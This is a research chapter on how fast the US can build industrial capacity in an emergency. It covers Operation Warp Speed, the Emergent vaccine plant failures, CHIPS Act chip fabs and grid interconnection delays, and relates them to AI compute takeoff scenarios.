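The government announced Operation Warp Speed on May 15, 2020. *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, gives the program's goal as 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. The program identified the points where a vaccine company would normally wait and removed the reason for waiting, either with funding or by other means.

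Officials began by backing six vaccine candidates that used three different technologies. Two of those technologies had never produced a licensed vaccine, so there was a real chance that any one of them would fail. By late March 2021 three of the six, from Pfizer, Moderna and Johnson & Johnson, had permission for emergency use. The other three companies, AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi, held about half the value of the initial production contracts, because officials had not known in advance which vaccines would work.

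The trial phases then overlapped. Vaccine companies normally test a product on a few dozen people, then on hundreds, then on thousands, and study the results of each phase before starting the next. Every Warp Speed company that had reached the third phase by January 2021 had started it before finishing the first. One told GAO that it reviewed its second-phase data in three weeks, when it would usually spend six months.

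The companies also started large-scale production before they knew whether their vaccines worked. Normally this would be reckless, because a failed trial would mean discarding the whole stock. The government made it affordable by buying doses in advance. According to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021), the government's awards between March and November 2020 were worth an estimated $12.8 billion and covered development and the first 600 million doses.

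The terms depended on what each company needed. Pfizer paid for its own development, and the government promised it $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, to be paid as doses arrived and only after the vaccine was authorized. Moderna needed cash sooner, so it got $430 million for trials and other development work, then a production contract at $12.25 a dose. The government paid that money as Moderna reached milestones, whether or not regulators approved the vaccine. Moderna would also earn a bonus of $3 a dose if its vaccine was authorized by January 31, 2021, and it met that deadline with six weeks to spare.

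By December 2020 the government had put priority ratings on 18 supply contracts under the Defense Production Act. Most of the companies told GAO that the ratings had helped, but the ratings also delayed other buyers' orders. By the spring, officials were seeing shortages among makers of other medicines, including the seasonal flu vaccine. The health department blamed worldwide demand more than the ratings. Demand was probably the main cause, but the ratings determined which buyers went short.

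GAO's *COVID-19* (2022) counts 76 armed services officials assigned to the program as of September 2021, and some Defense Department staff worked inside vaccine factories. When two plants couldn't hire enough quality-control staff, the program asked the department to lend them 16 people. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw construction, including two extra production suites at one site, and helped manufacturers get permits. It also oversaw seven agreements to expand capacity, some for basic supplies such as glass vials. The State Department sped up visas for foreign technicians needed to install and certify equipment made overseas.

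Regulators authorized the Pfizer vaccine on December 11, 2020, and Moderna's a week later. The first doses came early, but volume lagged. The companies had released 63.7 million doses by the end of January, about a fifth of the 300 million goal, and GAO concluded in February that the program had not yet met its production goal. Output then rose from an average of 8 million doses a week up to mid-February to 24 million a week afterwards. The total was 226 million on March 29. At 24 million a week, it would have passed 300 million around the third week of April, 11 months after the launch.

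By mid-March 2021, the Departments of Defense and Health and Human Services had committed at least $20 billion to Operation Warp Speed. Reuters later put the total at more than $30 billion (Taylor and Stewart 2022). That is a tiny fraction of the pandemic's cost, and small compared with what technology companies now spend on data centers in a year.

### The failure at Emergent BioSolutions

In 2012, the health department signed contracts for three standby vaccine production sites because vaccines had arrived too late for most people in the 2009 flu pandemic. The sites were supposed to be able to produce 50 million doses of flu vaccine within four months of a pandemic. One of them was Emergent BioSolutions' Bayview plant in Baltimore. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) reports that the government spent about $137 million setting up Emergent's site and the company spent another $62 million.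 Emergent said the renovation roughly doubled its production capacity.

The plant then sat almost unused. Before 2020 the government gave Emergent five small orders, worth $32 million in total. An internal review in 2018 found that two of the three sites were using none of their available capacity and the third only 7 percent. Outside manufacturers stayed away, partly because they feared the government would push them out in an emergency. Officials told GAO that keeping one such site ready cost $30 million to $60 million a year, while the government was spending about $4 million a year on production orders for all the sites. BARDA, the government's preparedness office, avoided certifying the sites as ready because it would then have owed them fees it had no money to pay.

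BARDA distinguished between capacity, meaning buildings and equipment, and capability, meaning skilled workers, materials and quality control. By 2020 Emergent had the capacity but not much of the capability, and the government had been told. A BARDA analysis on April 1 found "substantial evidence" that Emergent's Bayview plant did not comply with manufacturing standards. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected the plant the same month and found poorly trained staff and weak protection against contamination. The health department nevertheless awarded Emergent $628 million on May 24 to support production of the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines.

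These details come from *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a staff report of the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. The staff wrote it for two Democratic committee chairs, and it criticizes the Trump administration, which awarded the contract, more than the Biden administration. But it quotes heavily from the companies' own emails, which are damning on their own. In June 2020 Emergent's head of manufacturing wrote privately that to say quality had room to improve was "a huge understatement". A month later the same executive assured AstraZeneca that the plant had the right systems and people.

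Emergent began producing AstraZeneca's vaccine in late July, before it had fixed the known problems. Most of the temporary staff had little or no pharmaceutical experience. In October and November the plant lost seven batches to microbial contamination, and AstraZeneca sent its own team, which blamed poor cleaning, among other things. In December the plant lost about 30 million doses of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine to contamination and an equipment failure.

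In February 2021, about an hour before FDA inspectors toured the plant, employees took warning tags off two containers of vaccine material that had a possible quality problem. They put the tags back that evening. An outside consultant wrote that they did this to avoid drawing the inspectors' attention. Emergent later said it had been "forthcoming with the FDA", according to KFF Health News.

On March 5 Johnson & Johnson found that a batch of its vaccine had failed a test, and later testing traced the failure to material from AstraZeneca's vaccine. Emergent BioSolutions told the health department three weeks later. The government permanently moved AstraZeneca's production out of the plant on April 11 and paused the remaining production on April 16. The FDA's *Inspectional Observations* (2021), based on an inspection that month, states that there was "no assurance" that other batches had escaped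 cross-contamination. Emergent replied that it was confident it could achieve speed and quality at the same time.

The plant restarted production in August 2021, but Johnson & Johnson or the plant itself rejected six of the next 15 batches, or about 90 million doses. The health department ended the contract that November. In August 2022 the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis announced that the remaining 135 million doses from the restart were also unusable. This brought the total loss to about 525 million doses, including 60 million that expired in quarantine. The FDA had cleared about 180 million doses from before the pause, so the plant wasted roughly three quarters of what it made.

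The sums are less clear. The health department told the House Select Subcommittee that it had paid Emergent $330 million under the contract, while GAO lists $506 million for the order that reserved the plant's capacity. The Baltimore Banner reported that Emergent eventually closed Bayview and laid off hundreds of workers. Emergent BioSolutions (2025) announced in March that it had sold the plant for about $36.5 million.

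Americans got their vaccines anyway, because Pfizer and Moderna used other plants. Backing several companies had protected the program against a factory failure as well as a failed trial. A government that put all its AI chips in a single new data center would not have that protection.

### What the crash program compressed

Operation Warp Speed saved most of its time by having the government take on financial risk. Companies normally wait for a successful trial before starting large-scale production, because they don't want to pay to make a product that may fail. The government removed that wait by agreeing to pay either way. Changing the sequence of the trials saved several more months. Regulatory review was also faster, although the companies still ran full-scale trials and the FDA still wanted about two months of safety monitoring after the second dose.

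Factories were much harder to speed up. Nearly all the expansion that GAO describes took place at existing sites, where companies added production lines, switched from other products or hired contractors who already made medicines. Even there, workers were hard to find, and output rose gradually. Some materials took longer than usual to arrive. One plant waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that used to ship within a week, because global demand was high.

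Emergent's Bayview plant was the closest Warp Speed came to starting up a factory from scratch. It had a building, equipment, a large contract and some leniency from the FDA, but it lacked a workforce that had made vaccines at this scale before, and nobody could hire one in two months. Willow Run had a similar problem in 1942, when its building was ready well before its workers and tools could produce bombers in quantity. In both cases, the schedule depended on getting a finished plant to work properly, and money and urgency did little to speed that up.

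### Would an AI emergency unlock the same speed?

The argument that a government could build quickly in an AI race is that it would have at least as much reason to hurry as it had in 2020. It could use every Warp Speed tool on data centers and robot plants: funding projects before anyone knows which will work, giving orders priority ratings, and sending in Army engineers. Hanford, where the government built a new kind of plant on empty land in a little over a year, is good evidence that these tools can work even where no factories exist.

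The counterargument is that much of the work was done before Warp Speed began. Researchers had spent years on vaccines against related coronaviruses, and in 2013 the Defense Department's research agency gave Moderna a grant of up to $24.6 million for its vaccine technology. One company skipped some new animal safety studies because more than ten earlier ones had used the same technology. Most of the factories already existed. The vaccine needed a freezer but no grid connection of its own, while a large data center needs as much electricity as a city for as long as it runs.

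In an AI emergency, chips would already be in production, data center designs would be familiar, and dozens of large sites would be partly built. A government could take over some of these sites and finish them first, much as Operation Warp Speed took over vaccines that were already in development. This would work well for the first few months' worth of computing power, but it would help less with the new power plants and factories that the later chapters of the takeoff scenarios call for.

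Governments also have less financial risk to remove in AI than they did in 2020. Companies then held back because they might lose their money, and public funds changed that almost at once. AI companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers before they know what the returns will be. Government money could still matter further up the supply chain, where a manufacturer of transformers or gas turbines may not want to double its capacity for a boom that could end. But a new transformer factory takes time to build and staff, so the benefit would come a year or more later.

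Hanford shows that construction from nothing can be very fast, but the conditions were unusual. The country was in a declared war that nearly everyone supported, and it was prepared to evict residents and accept dangers that courts and the public wouldn't tolerate today. It had also just finished building the dams. Officials might believe there was an AI emergency long before the public did, especially if the evidence were secret. The government would then have to act with far less cooperation than it had in 1943.

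AI 2027 assumes robot factories will go up about five times faster than factories did in the war, but it gives no baseline. The wartime dates supply one. The Willow Run bomber plant took about 36 months to go from groundbreaking to full output, which would shrink to a little over seven months at five times the speed. Liberty ships took about two years to go from the first keel to peak production, which would shrink to about five months. The scenario allows four to six months. That roughly matches the assumed speedup if robots are like Liberty ships, a simple design that many yards can copy, but is somewhat too fast if they are more like bombers.

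## Chip factories under the CHIPS Act

The CHIPS and Science Act, which became law in August 2022, is the best recent test of how well the American government can get advanced factories built in peacetime. It provided $39 billion in subsidies, mostly for chip factories (fabs). Four of the biggest projects were on new sites: TSMC's in Arizona, Intel's in Ohio, Samsung's in Taylor, Texas, and Micron's in New York. By December 2026 only TSMC's was making chips in volume, and TSMC had started building it 16 months before the law passed.

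This is a poor record, but much of the delay came from companies that no longer wanted to finish quickly. A forecaster estimating how fast a government in a hurry could build a fab has to separate those delays from the rest.

### How a fab gets built

A fab needs a large site with little vibration, and a lot of water and power. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites estimates of about five million gallons of water a day and as much electricity as 50,000 homes. The company also needs permits, and state and local governments issue most of the environmental ones, according to CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*. The company then builds the shell, and inside it the cleanroom, where filtered air keeps dust off the chips. The shell accounts for 20 to 40 percent of the capital cost,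 and most of the rest is production equipment, which the industry calls tools.

TSMC's first Arizona fab shows how long each stage can take. TSMC announced the project in May 2020. According to Blackridge Research's *TSMC Arizona Fab*, TSMC bought the land that December, began construction in April 2021, finished the structure in July 2022 and received the first tools in December 2022. Volume production began in the last quarter of 2024. The company took 11 months from the announcement to start construction, another 20 months to receive the first tools, and about two more years to reach volume production.

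Before the tools go in, the company must show that the cleanroom's temperature, pressure and humidity are stable. Most tools take hours or days to install and tune. The big lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns, take much longer. VerWey notes that one of them travels in 40 freight containers, on 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

Engineers then run test wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, until enough of the chips work. This step, called qualification, is hard to speed up by adding staff. An advanced wafer takes around three months to go through hundreds of steps, so engineers may wait weeks to learn whether a change has helped. Customers also have to test their own designs on the new line. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has said that installing and certifying the tools usually takes about a year, according to a report posted on the industry site SemiWiki.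 The factory then still has to increase output to its full level.

In July 2026, Wei gave investors a longer figure on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), saying that it takes five to seven years to develop a new generation of chip technology, build the capacity and reach high volume, and that "there are no shortcuts." That figure includes inventing the technology, the longest part, which a company can skip if it copies a process it already runs elsewhere.

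### Build times in different countries

VerWey used an industry database to measure the time from the start of construction to the start of production for 635 fabs on new sites between 1990 and 2020. The average was 682 days. Japan was fastest at 584 days, followed by South Korea at 620 and Taiwan at 654. Europe and the Middle East averaged 690 days, the Americas 736 and Southeast Asia 781.

The gap between the United States and Taiwan widened over time. American fabs took 665 days on average in the 1990s and 918 days in the 2010s, while Taiwan's went from 610 to 642. But the American average for the 2010s is based on only 22 fabs, and they may not have been the same kind of fab as Taiwan's. To account for size, VerWey looked separately at fabs that can start at least 100,000 wafers a month. The four in Taiwan took 731 days, longer than Taiwan's overall average, and the United States had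 built none.

VerWey plausibly blames American permitting for part of the slowdown, but these figures can't show that. They measure time from the start of construction, and by then a company has normally obtained the permits it needs to build. The measured slowdown must come mostly from what happens on site, such as construction methods, labor, tool installation or a company's choice to go slowly. The study also leaves out extensions to existing fabs, as well as projects unfinished at the end of 2020, which would tend to include the slowest ones.

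Exyte, a construction company that builds fabs around the world, estimates that a fab takes twice as long to build in the US as in Taiwan, about 38 months against 19, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. This gap is bigger than the one VerWey found, but the estimate is based on a contractor's experience rather than a sample of fabs.

TSMC has built similar fabs in several countries, so comparing them is a fairer test. Its 5-nanometer (nm) fab in Tainan, Taiwan, went from groundbreaking in January 2018 to volume production in a little over two years. The first Arizona fab, which uses the same family of processes, took about three and a half years. The fab in Kumamoto, Japan, where crews worked around the clock, reached volume production in December 2024, about 32 months after construction began, but it makes older and simpler chips. Arizona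 was slower than both, but it was also TSMC's first advanced fab outside Taiwan, and much of the construction took place during the pandemic.

### The public money

The government made its first binding award under the CHIPS Act more than two years after the law passed. The Commerce Department had to staff a new office, and opened applications in February 2023. It then negotiated a preliminary agreement and then a final contract with each company. The first final award, in September 2024, was $123 million for Polar Semiconductor, a small Minnesota manufacturer. By comparison, Operation Warp Speed signed a contract with Pfizer about two months after the program began.

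The large awards came in quick succession after the November 2024 election. TSMC got $6.6 billion, Intel $7.86 billion, Samsung about $4.7 billion and Micron about $6.1 billion. The companies received the money in stages as they met construction and production milestones, and TSMC had received its first $1.5 billion by the end of the year.

The wait delayed construction less than it might have. ITIF's *The CHIPS Program Office Needs to Think Like Economic Developers, Not Bankers* (2024) counted more than $231 billion in announced investments by January 2024 and noted that many companies had begun work because they expected a share of the funding. Companies could also claim a 25 percent tax credit on fabs and tools without negotiating, and Congress raised it to 35 percent in July 2025. For a large project, the credit is worth more than the grant. TSMC's grant, for example, was about a tenth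 of the $65 billion it then planned to spend.

Intel also won up to about $3 billion for the Secure Enclave program, under which it makes advanced chips for defense and intelligence agencies. The government chose to pay for protected production at a commercial company instead of building its own fab. Congress took the money out of the CHIPS subsidies, which is partly why Intel's main grant shrank from the $8.5 billion in its preliminary agreement.

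In August 2025 the Trump administration turned Intel's subsidy into a shareholding. The government agreed to pay $8.9 billion for 9.9 percent of the company, using $5.7 billion in unpaid grants and $3.2 billion from the Secure Enclave program. Intel had already received $2.2 billion in grants. The deal gave Intel the $5.7 billion immediately and released it from most of its grant obligations, apart from those under Secure Enclave. The government became one of Intel's largest shareholders but gave up the grant's milestones, its main means of holding the company to a construction schedule.

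### Promised and actual dates

The table gives the date each company first set for production, the main revision, and the actual or latest date.

| Fab | First date | Revised date | Actual or latest date | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first | 2024 | First half of 2025 | Late 2024 (actual) | Shortage of skilled installers |
| TSMC Arizona, second | 2026 | 2028 | Second half of 2027 | Uncertain demand |
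| TSMC Arizona, third | By 2030 | None | By 2030 | No delay so far |
| Intel Ohio, first | 2025 | 2027 | 2030–31 | Weak demand and company finances |
| Samsung Taylor | Second half of 2024 | 2026 | Trial runs December 2026, full production early 2027 | Lack of customers |
| Micron Idaho, first | 2025 (first cleanroom) | Second half of 2027 | Mid-2027, as of December 2025 | Probably the 2023 slump in memory chips |
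| Micron New York, first | 2025–30, with construction from 2024 | 2028 | 2030, as of January 2026 | Environmental review and longer construction |

Intel's Ohio project has the longest delay and the clearest cause. In its *Ohio One Construction Timeline Update* (2025), Intel moved the start of operations to 2030 or 2031, saying that production had to match "the needs of our business and broader market demand". A company might prefer that explanation to admitting it was short of money, and Intel had just lost almost $19 billion in a year. Either way, Intel chose to slow down. It had been building continuously since 2022, so permits and labor weren't the problem. In July 2025 it slowed Ohio again and canceled planned plants in Germany and Poland, according to ENR's *Intel Again Eases Construction Pace on $28B Ohio Chip Plants*.

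Concerns about demand also led Intel to pause work for a year on Fab 62, at its long-established site in Chandler, Arizona, after it had completed the building's shell, according to Focal News' *Intel Resumes Construction on Fab 62 in Chandler, Targets 2028 Production* (2026).

Samsung chose Taylor, Texas, in November 2021 and planned to start production there in the second half of 2024. It struggled to find customers, changed the planned process from 4 nm to 2 nm, and delayed the start. In July 2025 Tesla placed an order worth $16.5 billion. *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early* (Farooqui, 2026) links the faster pace since then to that order. Even so, *Samsung Sets Taylor Fab 1 Start by End of 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts full-scale production in early 2027, more than two years after the original date.

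TSMC's first fab is the best example of a labor delay. In July 2023 the company moved production to 2025 because it couldn't find enough people experienced in installing advanced tools. It wanted to bring in technicians from Taiwan, which local unions opposed until the two sides reached an agreement that December. Despite the fab's reputation for being badly late, TSMC began volume production there in the last quarter of 2024, ahead of the revised date and within the year it had first announced.

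TSMC postponed its second Arizona fab in early 2024 for a different reason. TechPowerUp quoted its chairman, Mark Liu, as saying that the choice of technology for an overseas fab "is a decision of customers' demand in that area". Liu also mentioned uncertainty over American subsidies, so the slow awards may have contributed. They can't have been the main reason for the delays in Ohio and Taylor, since Intel and Samsung slowed down or kept waiting after their awards were final.

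### Environmental review

Micron's New York fab is the clearest case of delay by government procedure. Earlier fabs had trouble mainly with the Clean Air Act, which requires some permits before construction can start. CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction* warned in 2022 that the CHIPS Act would add another obstacle. Its subsidies were meant to speed up construction, but federal money brings a project under the National Environmental Policy Act, which could delay it by requiring agencies to study the environmental effects of what they fund.

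For most of the large projects this did little harm, because the companies had already started building. In October 2024 a new law also exempted many subsidized fabs, including those that began construction before the end of that year. Micron hadn't started building in New York, where its site included wetlands and the habitat of protected bats. The project went through a full federal and state review that ended in November 2025, and Micron broke ground in January 2026, about two years later than planned.

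The review accounts for only part of the delay. During the review, Micron lengthened its estimate of construction time and decided to build a second fab in Idaho before the first one in New York. Micron already had a workforce and a research center in Idaho, so it could expect to produce chips there sooner.

### Business decisions and the state

Six fabs in the table missed or postponed a date. Intel's, Samsung's, TSMC's second and probably Micron's in Idaho did so mainly because the company doubted that it could sell the chips. These delays should not count as failures to carry out a construction project. Intel, for example, could have built faster in Ohio but decided not to.

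But the government was partly responsible for those decisions, because it designed a program that left companies with the risk of weak demand. It paid part of the cost of building a fab under the CHIPS Act but, outside Secure Enclave, made few commitments to buy the fab's output. In the wartime plant program and Operation Warp Speed, the government had taken on that risk itself. Tesla's order seems to have helped Samsung's schedule more than the grant did, although demand for AI chips was rising everywhere and probably helped too.

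The government's stake in Intel is further evidence that cash was not enough. A year after the government paid for the shares, WYSU's *Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor fab* (2026) reported that the fab was still due to open in 2031 and that Intel was waiting for customers. Intel had spent a little over $5 billion on a campus planned to cost $28 billion. JobsOhio's *Intel in Ohio* reports that crews installed the first major structural truss in October 2026.

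By then Intel needed the capacity. James (2026), in *Intel's fab roadmap examined*, describes how Intel canceled fabs in three countries and then ran out of capacity. Intel has always kept the option of speeding up the Ohio project, but even with unlimited demand it could probably save only about a year. A county official told WYSU that, as far as the official knew, Intel hadn't ordered the chipmaking machines, which take about two years to arrive. If Intel had ordered them in December 2026, they would have arrived at the end of 2028, and installation and qualification would have taken another one to two years, putting the start of production between late 2029 and late 2030.

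### Have TSMC's later fabs sped up?

TSMC has brought its plans forward since AI demand took off. In January 2026, Wei moved the second Arizona fab from 2028 to the second half of 2027 because American customers had pressed for it (Focus Taiwan, 2026). TSMC began work on its third fab in April 2025, about a year ahead of plan, and broke ground on a fifth on December 4, 2026. It now plans to spend $265 billion in Arizona.

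The evidence from individual stages is more mixed. TSMC had begun building the second fab by December 2022, so production in late 2027 would come almost five years after construction started, compared with three and a half years for the first. The company had little reason to hurry for much of that time. It has strong reason to hurry on the third fab, but Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reports that the first tools are due in September 2027, 29 months after construction began. The same stage took 20 months at the first fab.

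If TSMC has become faster, the gain is in the stage after the tools arrive. Chen reports that the tools will enter the second fab in the last quarter of 2026, which leaves at most about 14 months to reach volume production in 2027, compared with two years at the first fab. This speedup is likely because the site now has experienced staff and local suppliers, but it hasn't happened yet. In early 2025, TweakTown's *TSMC to begin construction on 3rd fab in Arizona in mid-2025* reported that the tools were due by March 2026. Their arrival has since slipped by at least six months, while the production date has moved earlier, so the schedule has little slack.

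Groundbreakings are weak evidence of speed. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) notes that TSMC gave no production date for the new building. Companies also had a financial reason to start in 2026, because the tax credit under the 2022 law covered only projects that began construction before 2027.

### A new domestic fab within two years

Some takeoff scenarios need far more chips within a year or two of a government's decision to act. If those chips had to come from new American fabs, the fabs would have to reach volume production faster than any advanced example so far. TSMC's first Arizona fab took about four and a half years from announcement to volume production, consistent with the forum scenario's assumption of more than four years. Weak demand did little to delay it, so it is a better guide than the Ohio or Taylor projects.

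The latest plans are no faster. *TSMC's $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn't make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031* (Downing, 2026) describes a filing that TSMC made in Texas in November 2026, four months after Wei told investors the gap between demand and supply was "so big". TSMC is the most experienced builder of advanced fabs and has customers waiting, but it still allowed more than four years to start making these chips. Most of the $14 billion for tools is budgeted for 2030. A company applying for local tax breaks has some reason to promise a date it can easily meet, so the schedule may be longer than TSMC expects to need.

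A crash program could be faster. Suppose the government provided a site with permits on the first day, guaranteed to buy the output, and had the tools ordered in time. If construction took 20 months before the tools arrived, as at the first Arizona fab, and qualification took the year Wei describes, volume production would begin after 32 months. TSMC's Tainan fab took about 27. To get below 24 months, the United States would need to build faster than TSMC did in Taiwan, and the fab would still be some way from full output.

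Building a fab in two years is physically possible. Japan's average in VerWey's data is about 19 months, though most of those fabs were simpler and the figure excludes the time before construction. An advanced American fab normally takes four to five years, and about two and a half to three looks achievable in an emergency. Getting the tools may be harder than building the fab quickly, because American priority orders don't bind ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines.

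A government could save the most time by starting with a building that already exists. Intel began installing tools in the finished shell of Fab 62 in October 2026 and expects mass production in late 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona*. At that pace, a government starting with a finished shell would still wait roughly two years for mass production, or perhaps one if the owner already runs the same process next door. For a short forecast, the number of half-finished fabs when the decision is made therefore matters more than how quickly the government can start new ones.

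### Existing fabs and packaging lines

The quickest way to make more AI chips within a few months is to switch existing capacity from other products. TSMC is already doing something like this. Wei told investors that, while new fabs were under construction, the company was converting 5 nm tools in Taiwan to make 3 nm chips and getting more wafers out of its existing fabs.

The first Arizona fab shows how much chip production a government could redirect. It mostly serves ordinary customers, and Apple expects it to make more than 100 million chips for its products in 2026. It uses the generation of technology that Nvidia's H100 is made with. TSMC originally planned for 20,000 wafers a month, and a wafer has room for about 60 chips of the H100's size. Half of those wafers would hold about 7 million H100-sized chips a year before losses to defects, around a third of the H100-equivalents that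 Dean's forecast adds worldwide in 2026. The government could probably use the Defense Production Act to give priority to orders for AI chips, which would leave Apple with fewer phones to sell. The first chips would come out within months if the design already suited the line.

Those chips couldn't be used without advanced packaging. Wei said in July 2026 that packaging capacity was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth". TSMC is still in the early stages of building its first packaging plant in Arizona. Amkor, an American packaging company, is building another nearby that it expects to open in early 2028. Until plants like these open, most advanced AI processors made in Arizona have to go to Asia for packaging, where an American priority order doesn't apply. A government that wanted a complete domestic supply would get more from a packaging line in 2027 than from another fab in 2031.

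Packaging is also easier to expand, because its patterns are coarser and it can use older buildings. In August 2024 TSMC bought a disused display factory in Tainan, and within about a year it was installing packaging equipment there. Memory is harder to expand because it is made in separate fabs, and Micron's first new one in Idaho isn't due to produce wafers until mid-2027.

More chips would help only if customers had somewhere to run them. An analyst on the July call asked Wei about data center delays and power shortages. Wei answered that TSMC checks the progress of its customers' buildings, down to the racks, to make sure its chips don't end up in storage.

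## Grid connection and power for data centers

In the United States, a new power plant typically takes about five years to go from applying for a grid connection to operating. But xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had 100,000 chips running in Memphis about four months after construction started, because it brought its own generators. A forecaster who uses the wrong timeline will be off by years. The grid timeline is the better guide to how fast the country's electricity supply can grow, while the Memphis one better indicates how soon a single determined company can switch on a data center.

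### The two queues

An interconnection queue is a list of projects waiting for permission to connect to the grid. Power plants wait in one queue, and large users of electricity, such as data centers, wait in another. A data center on grid power depends on both, because a utility can't commit to supplying it without enough generation.

A power plant developer first applies to the grid operator with a site, a size and a deposit. Engineers then model the grid with the plant attached and look for lines or transformers that would overload. According to Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2025), these studies establish what new equipment the grid needs and assign its cost. If the developer accepts that cost, it signs an interconnection agreement, and construction of the plant and the grid upgrades can begin. Developers who find the cost too high usually withdraw, which can change the cost for everyone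 else and force the engineers to redo their studies.

Seel (2025) notes in *Queued Up*, a slide presentation from the same laboratory, that the process dates from 2003, when the grid had fewer, larger power plants. In 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power transmission, told grid operators to study projects in batches instead of one at a time, and to require more money and evidence of readiness from applicants.

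PJM, the largest regional grid operator, covers all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, plus Washington, D.C. PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026) describes one batch that had 306 projects in the first phase of study, 216 in the second and 130 in the third. The main studies took an average of 120, 183 and 152 days in the three phases, or 15 months in total, not counting the gaps between phases or any construction.

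Data centers have generally obtained power by applying to their local utility, as large users normally do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (2026). The utility studies whether its lines and substations can carry the load, the customer agrees to pay for some or all of the upgrades, and they sign a service agreement, often with a minimum monthly payment. The substation then has to be built. Waits are harder to measure than for power plants because each utility has its own procedure. In 2024, Dominion Energy, which serves the world's largest cluster of data centers in northern Virginia, said the largest new data centers could wait up to seven years.

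### Why queue totals mislead

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory publishes the standard figures on power plants' requests to connect to the grid. According to its July 2026 edition, which the American Public Power Association summarizes, 2,061 GW of generation and storage were in the queues at the end of 2025. That total was more than one and a half times the capacity of all US power plants, but it was 10 percent lower than a year earlier and well below the peak of nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023.

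Most of this capacity will never be built. Of the capacity that developers requested between 2000 and 2020, 13 percent was operating by the end of 2025 and 75 percent had been withdrawn. Even among capacity with a signed agreement, more than 40 percent is withdrawn. Many requests were speculative because applying used to be cheap. A developer could ask to connect at several sites, see which had the smallest upgrade bill and drop the rest. Other developers withdraw because they can't find a buyer for the power or because the county refuses a land-use permit.

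An interconnection queue can shrink without more plants getting built, because developers also withdraw projects. Interconnection.fyi's *2024 to 2025 queue changes* counts 733 GW of withdrawals in 2025, 481 GW of new requests and only 50 GW that began operating. Some withdrawals are purely administrative. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 PJM told developers with old requests to reapply under its new process, and that 353 projects totaling 43 GW dropped out of the count when their developers didn't.

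Waiting times are a more useful measure. In the laboratory's data for 2025, the median time from request to signed agreement was well over three years, and the median time to commercial operation was more than five. Interconnection.fyi, which supplies much of that data, found that plants that began operating in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5 years for those that began in 2025. Half a year is a short period, but projects that withdrew also did so sooner, after a median of 21 months instead of 35, which suggests that the 2023 reform is working.

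These medians cover only the plants that were built, and most of those applied around 2020 or 2021, under the old rules. A plant that applies today might take less time. The medians also measure the time until a plant starts running, which includes time that developers spent on financing or waiting for equipment, so the grid operator did not cause all five years of delay.

Requests from large users are even less reliable as a forecast. By late 2025 they totaled more than 220 GW in ERCOT, the grid that serves most of Texas, where demand has peaked at about 86 GW. Developers often take one planned data center to several utilities and build it wherever they get power first. When the utility AEP Ohio began requiring new data centers to pay for most of the capacity they reserved, whether or not they used it, its list of requests fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW.

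Capacity that developers are building is a better guide. According to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026), developers added 53 GW in 2025 and planned to add 86 GW in 2026. But solar makes up 51 percent of the planned capacity, batteries 28 percent and wind 14 percent. If solar farms average a quarter of their maximum output and wind farms about a third, the 86 GW would supply an average of roughly 20 GW, before subtracting the old plants that close.

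### Who can say no

No single authority decides whether a data center gets power. The main ones are:

| Body | What it decides |
|---|---|
| FERC | Rates and terms for interstate transmission, and the rules of most regional grid operators |
| Regional grid operators | Studies of new power plants and the reliability of the regional grid |
| State utility commissions and siting boards | Retail electricity rates and the routes of most power lines |
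| Utilities | Connections for large users, including new substations |
| State and local environmental agencies | Most air permits for on-site generators |
| Counties and cities | Zoning and building permits |

The President appoints FERC's commissioners, but FERC is independent by law, and the President doesn't control the other bodies. Much of the West and Southeast has no regional grid operator, so utilities there also manage the queue of power plants waiting to connect to the grid.

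Texas is the main exception to federal oversight, because ERCOT's grid has very little connection to other states and mostly falls outside FERC's jurisdiction. ERCOT also connects plants faster, probably because of its "connect and manage" rule, according to pv magazine's *ERCOT outperformed on interconnection in 2024 likely due to connect and manage* (2026). Elsewhere, a plant may have to wait for upgrades on distant lines so that the grid can carry its full output at busy times. ERCOT requires only the local upgrades and cuts the plant's output when the lines are full, so developers connect earlier but lose some sales. A crash program could copy this rule elsewhere without waiting for equipment to be manufactured.

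### Federal attempts to go faster

In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to speed up the connection of large users, arguing that those on interstate transmission lines were "squarely within the Commission's jurisdiction". FERC responded on June 18, 2026 with orders to the six regional grid operators it regulates rather than a national rule. The operators had 60 days to justify their rules for large users or propose changes (FERC, 2026). FERC wanted faster studies, fair sharing of costs, and better terms for data centers that bring their own generation or can cut their demand.

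The orders changed no rates or rules by themselves, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026). Latitude Media's *One Senate Democrat’s answer to Trump’s ratepayer protection pledge* reports that FERC also declined to take over the connection process, which has historically belonged to the states. FERC left the national rulemaking open, so it could still act later. Howland's *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (2026) reports that one commissioner said FERC would dictate solutions if the grid operators failed to find their own.

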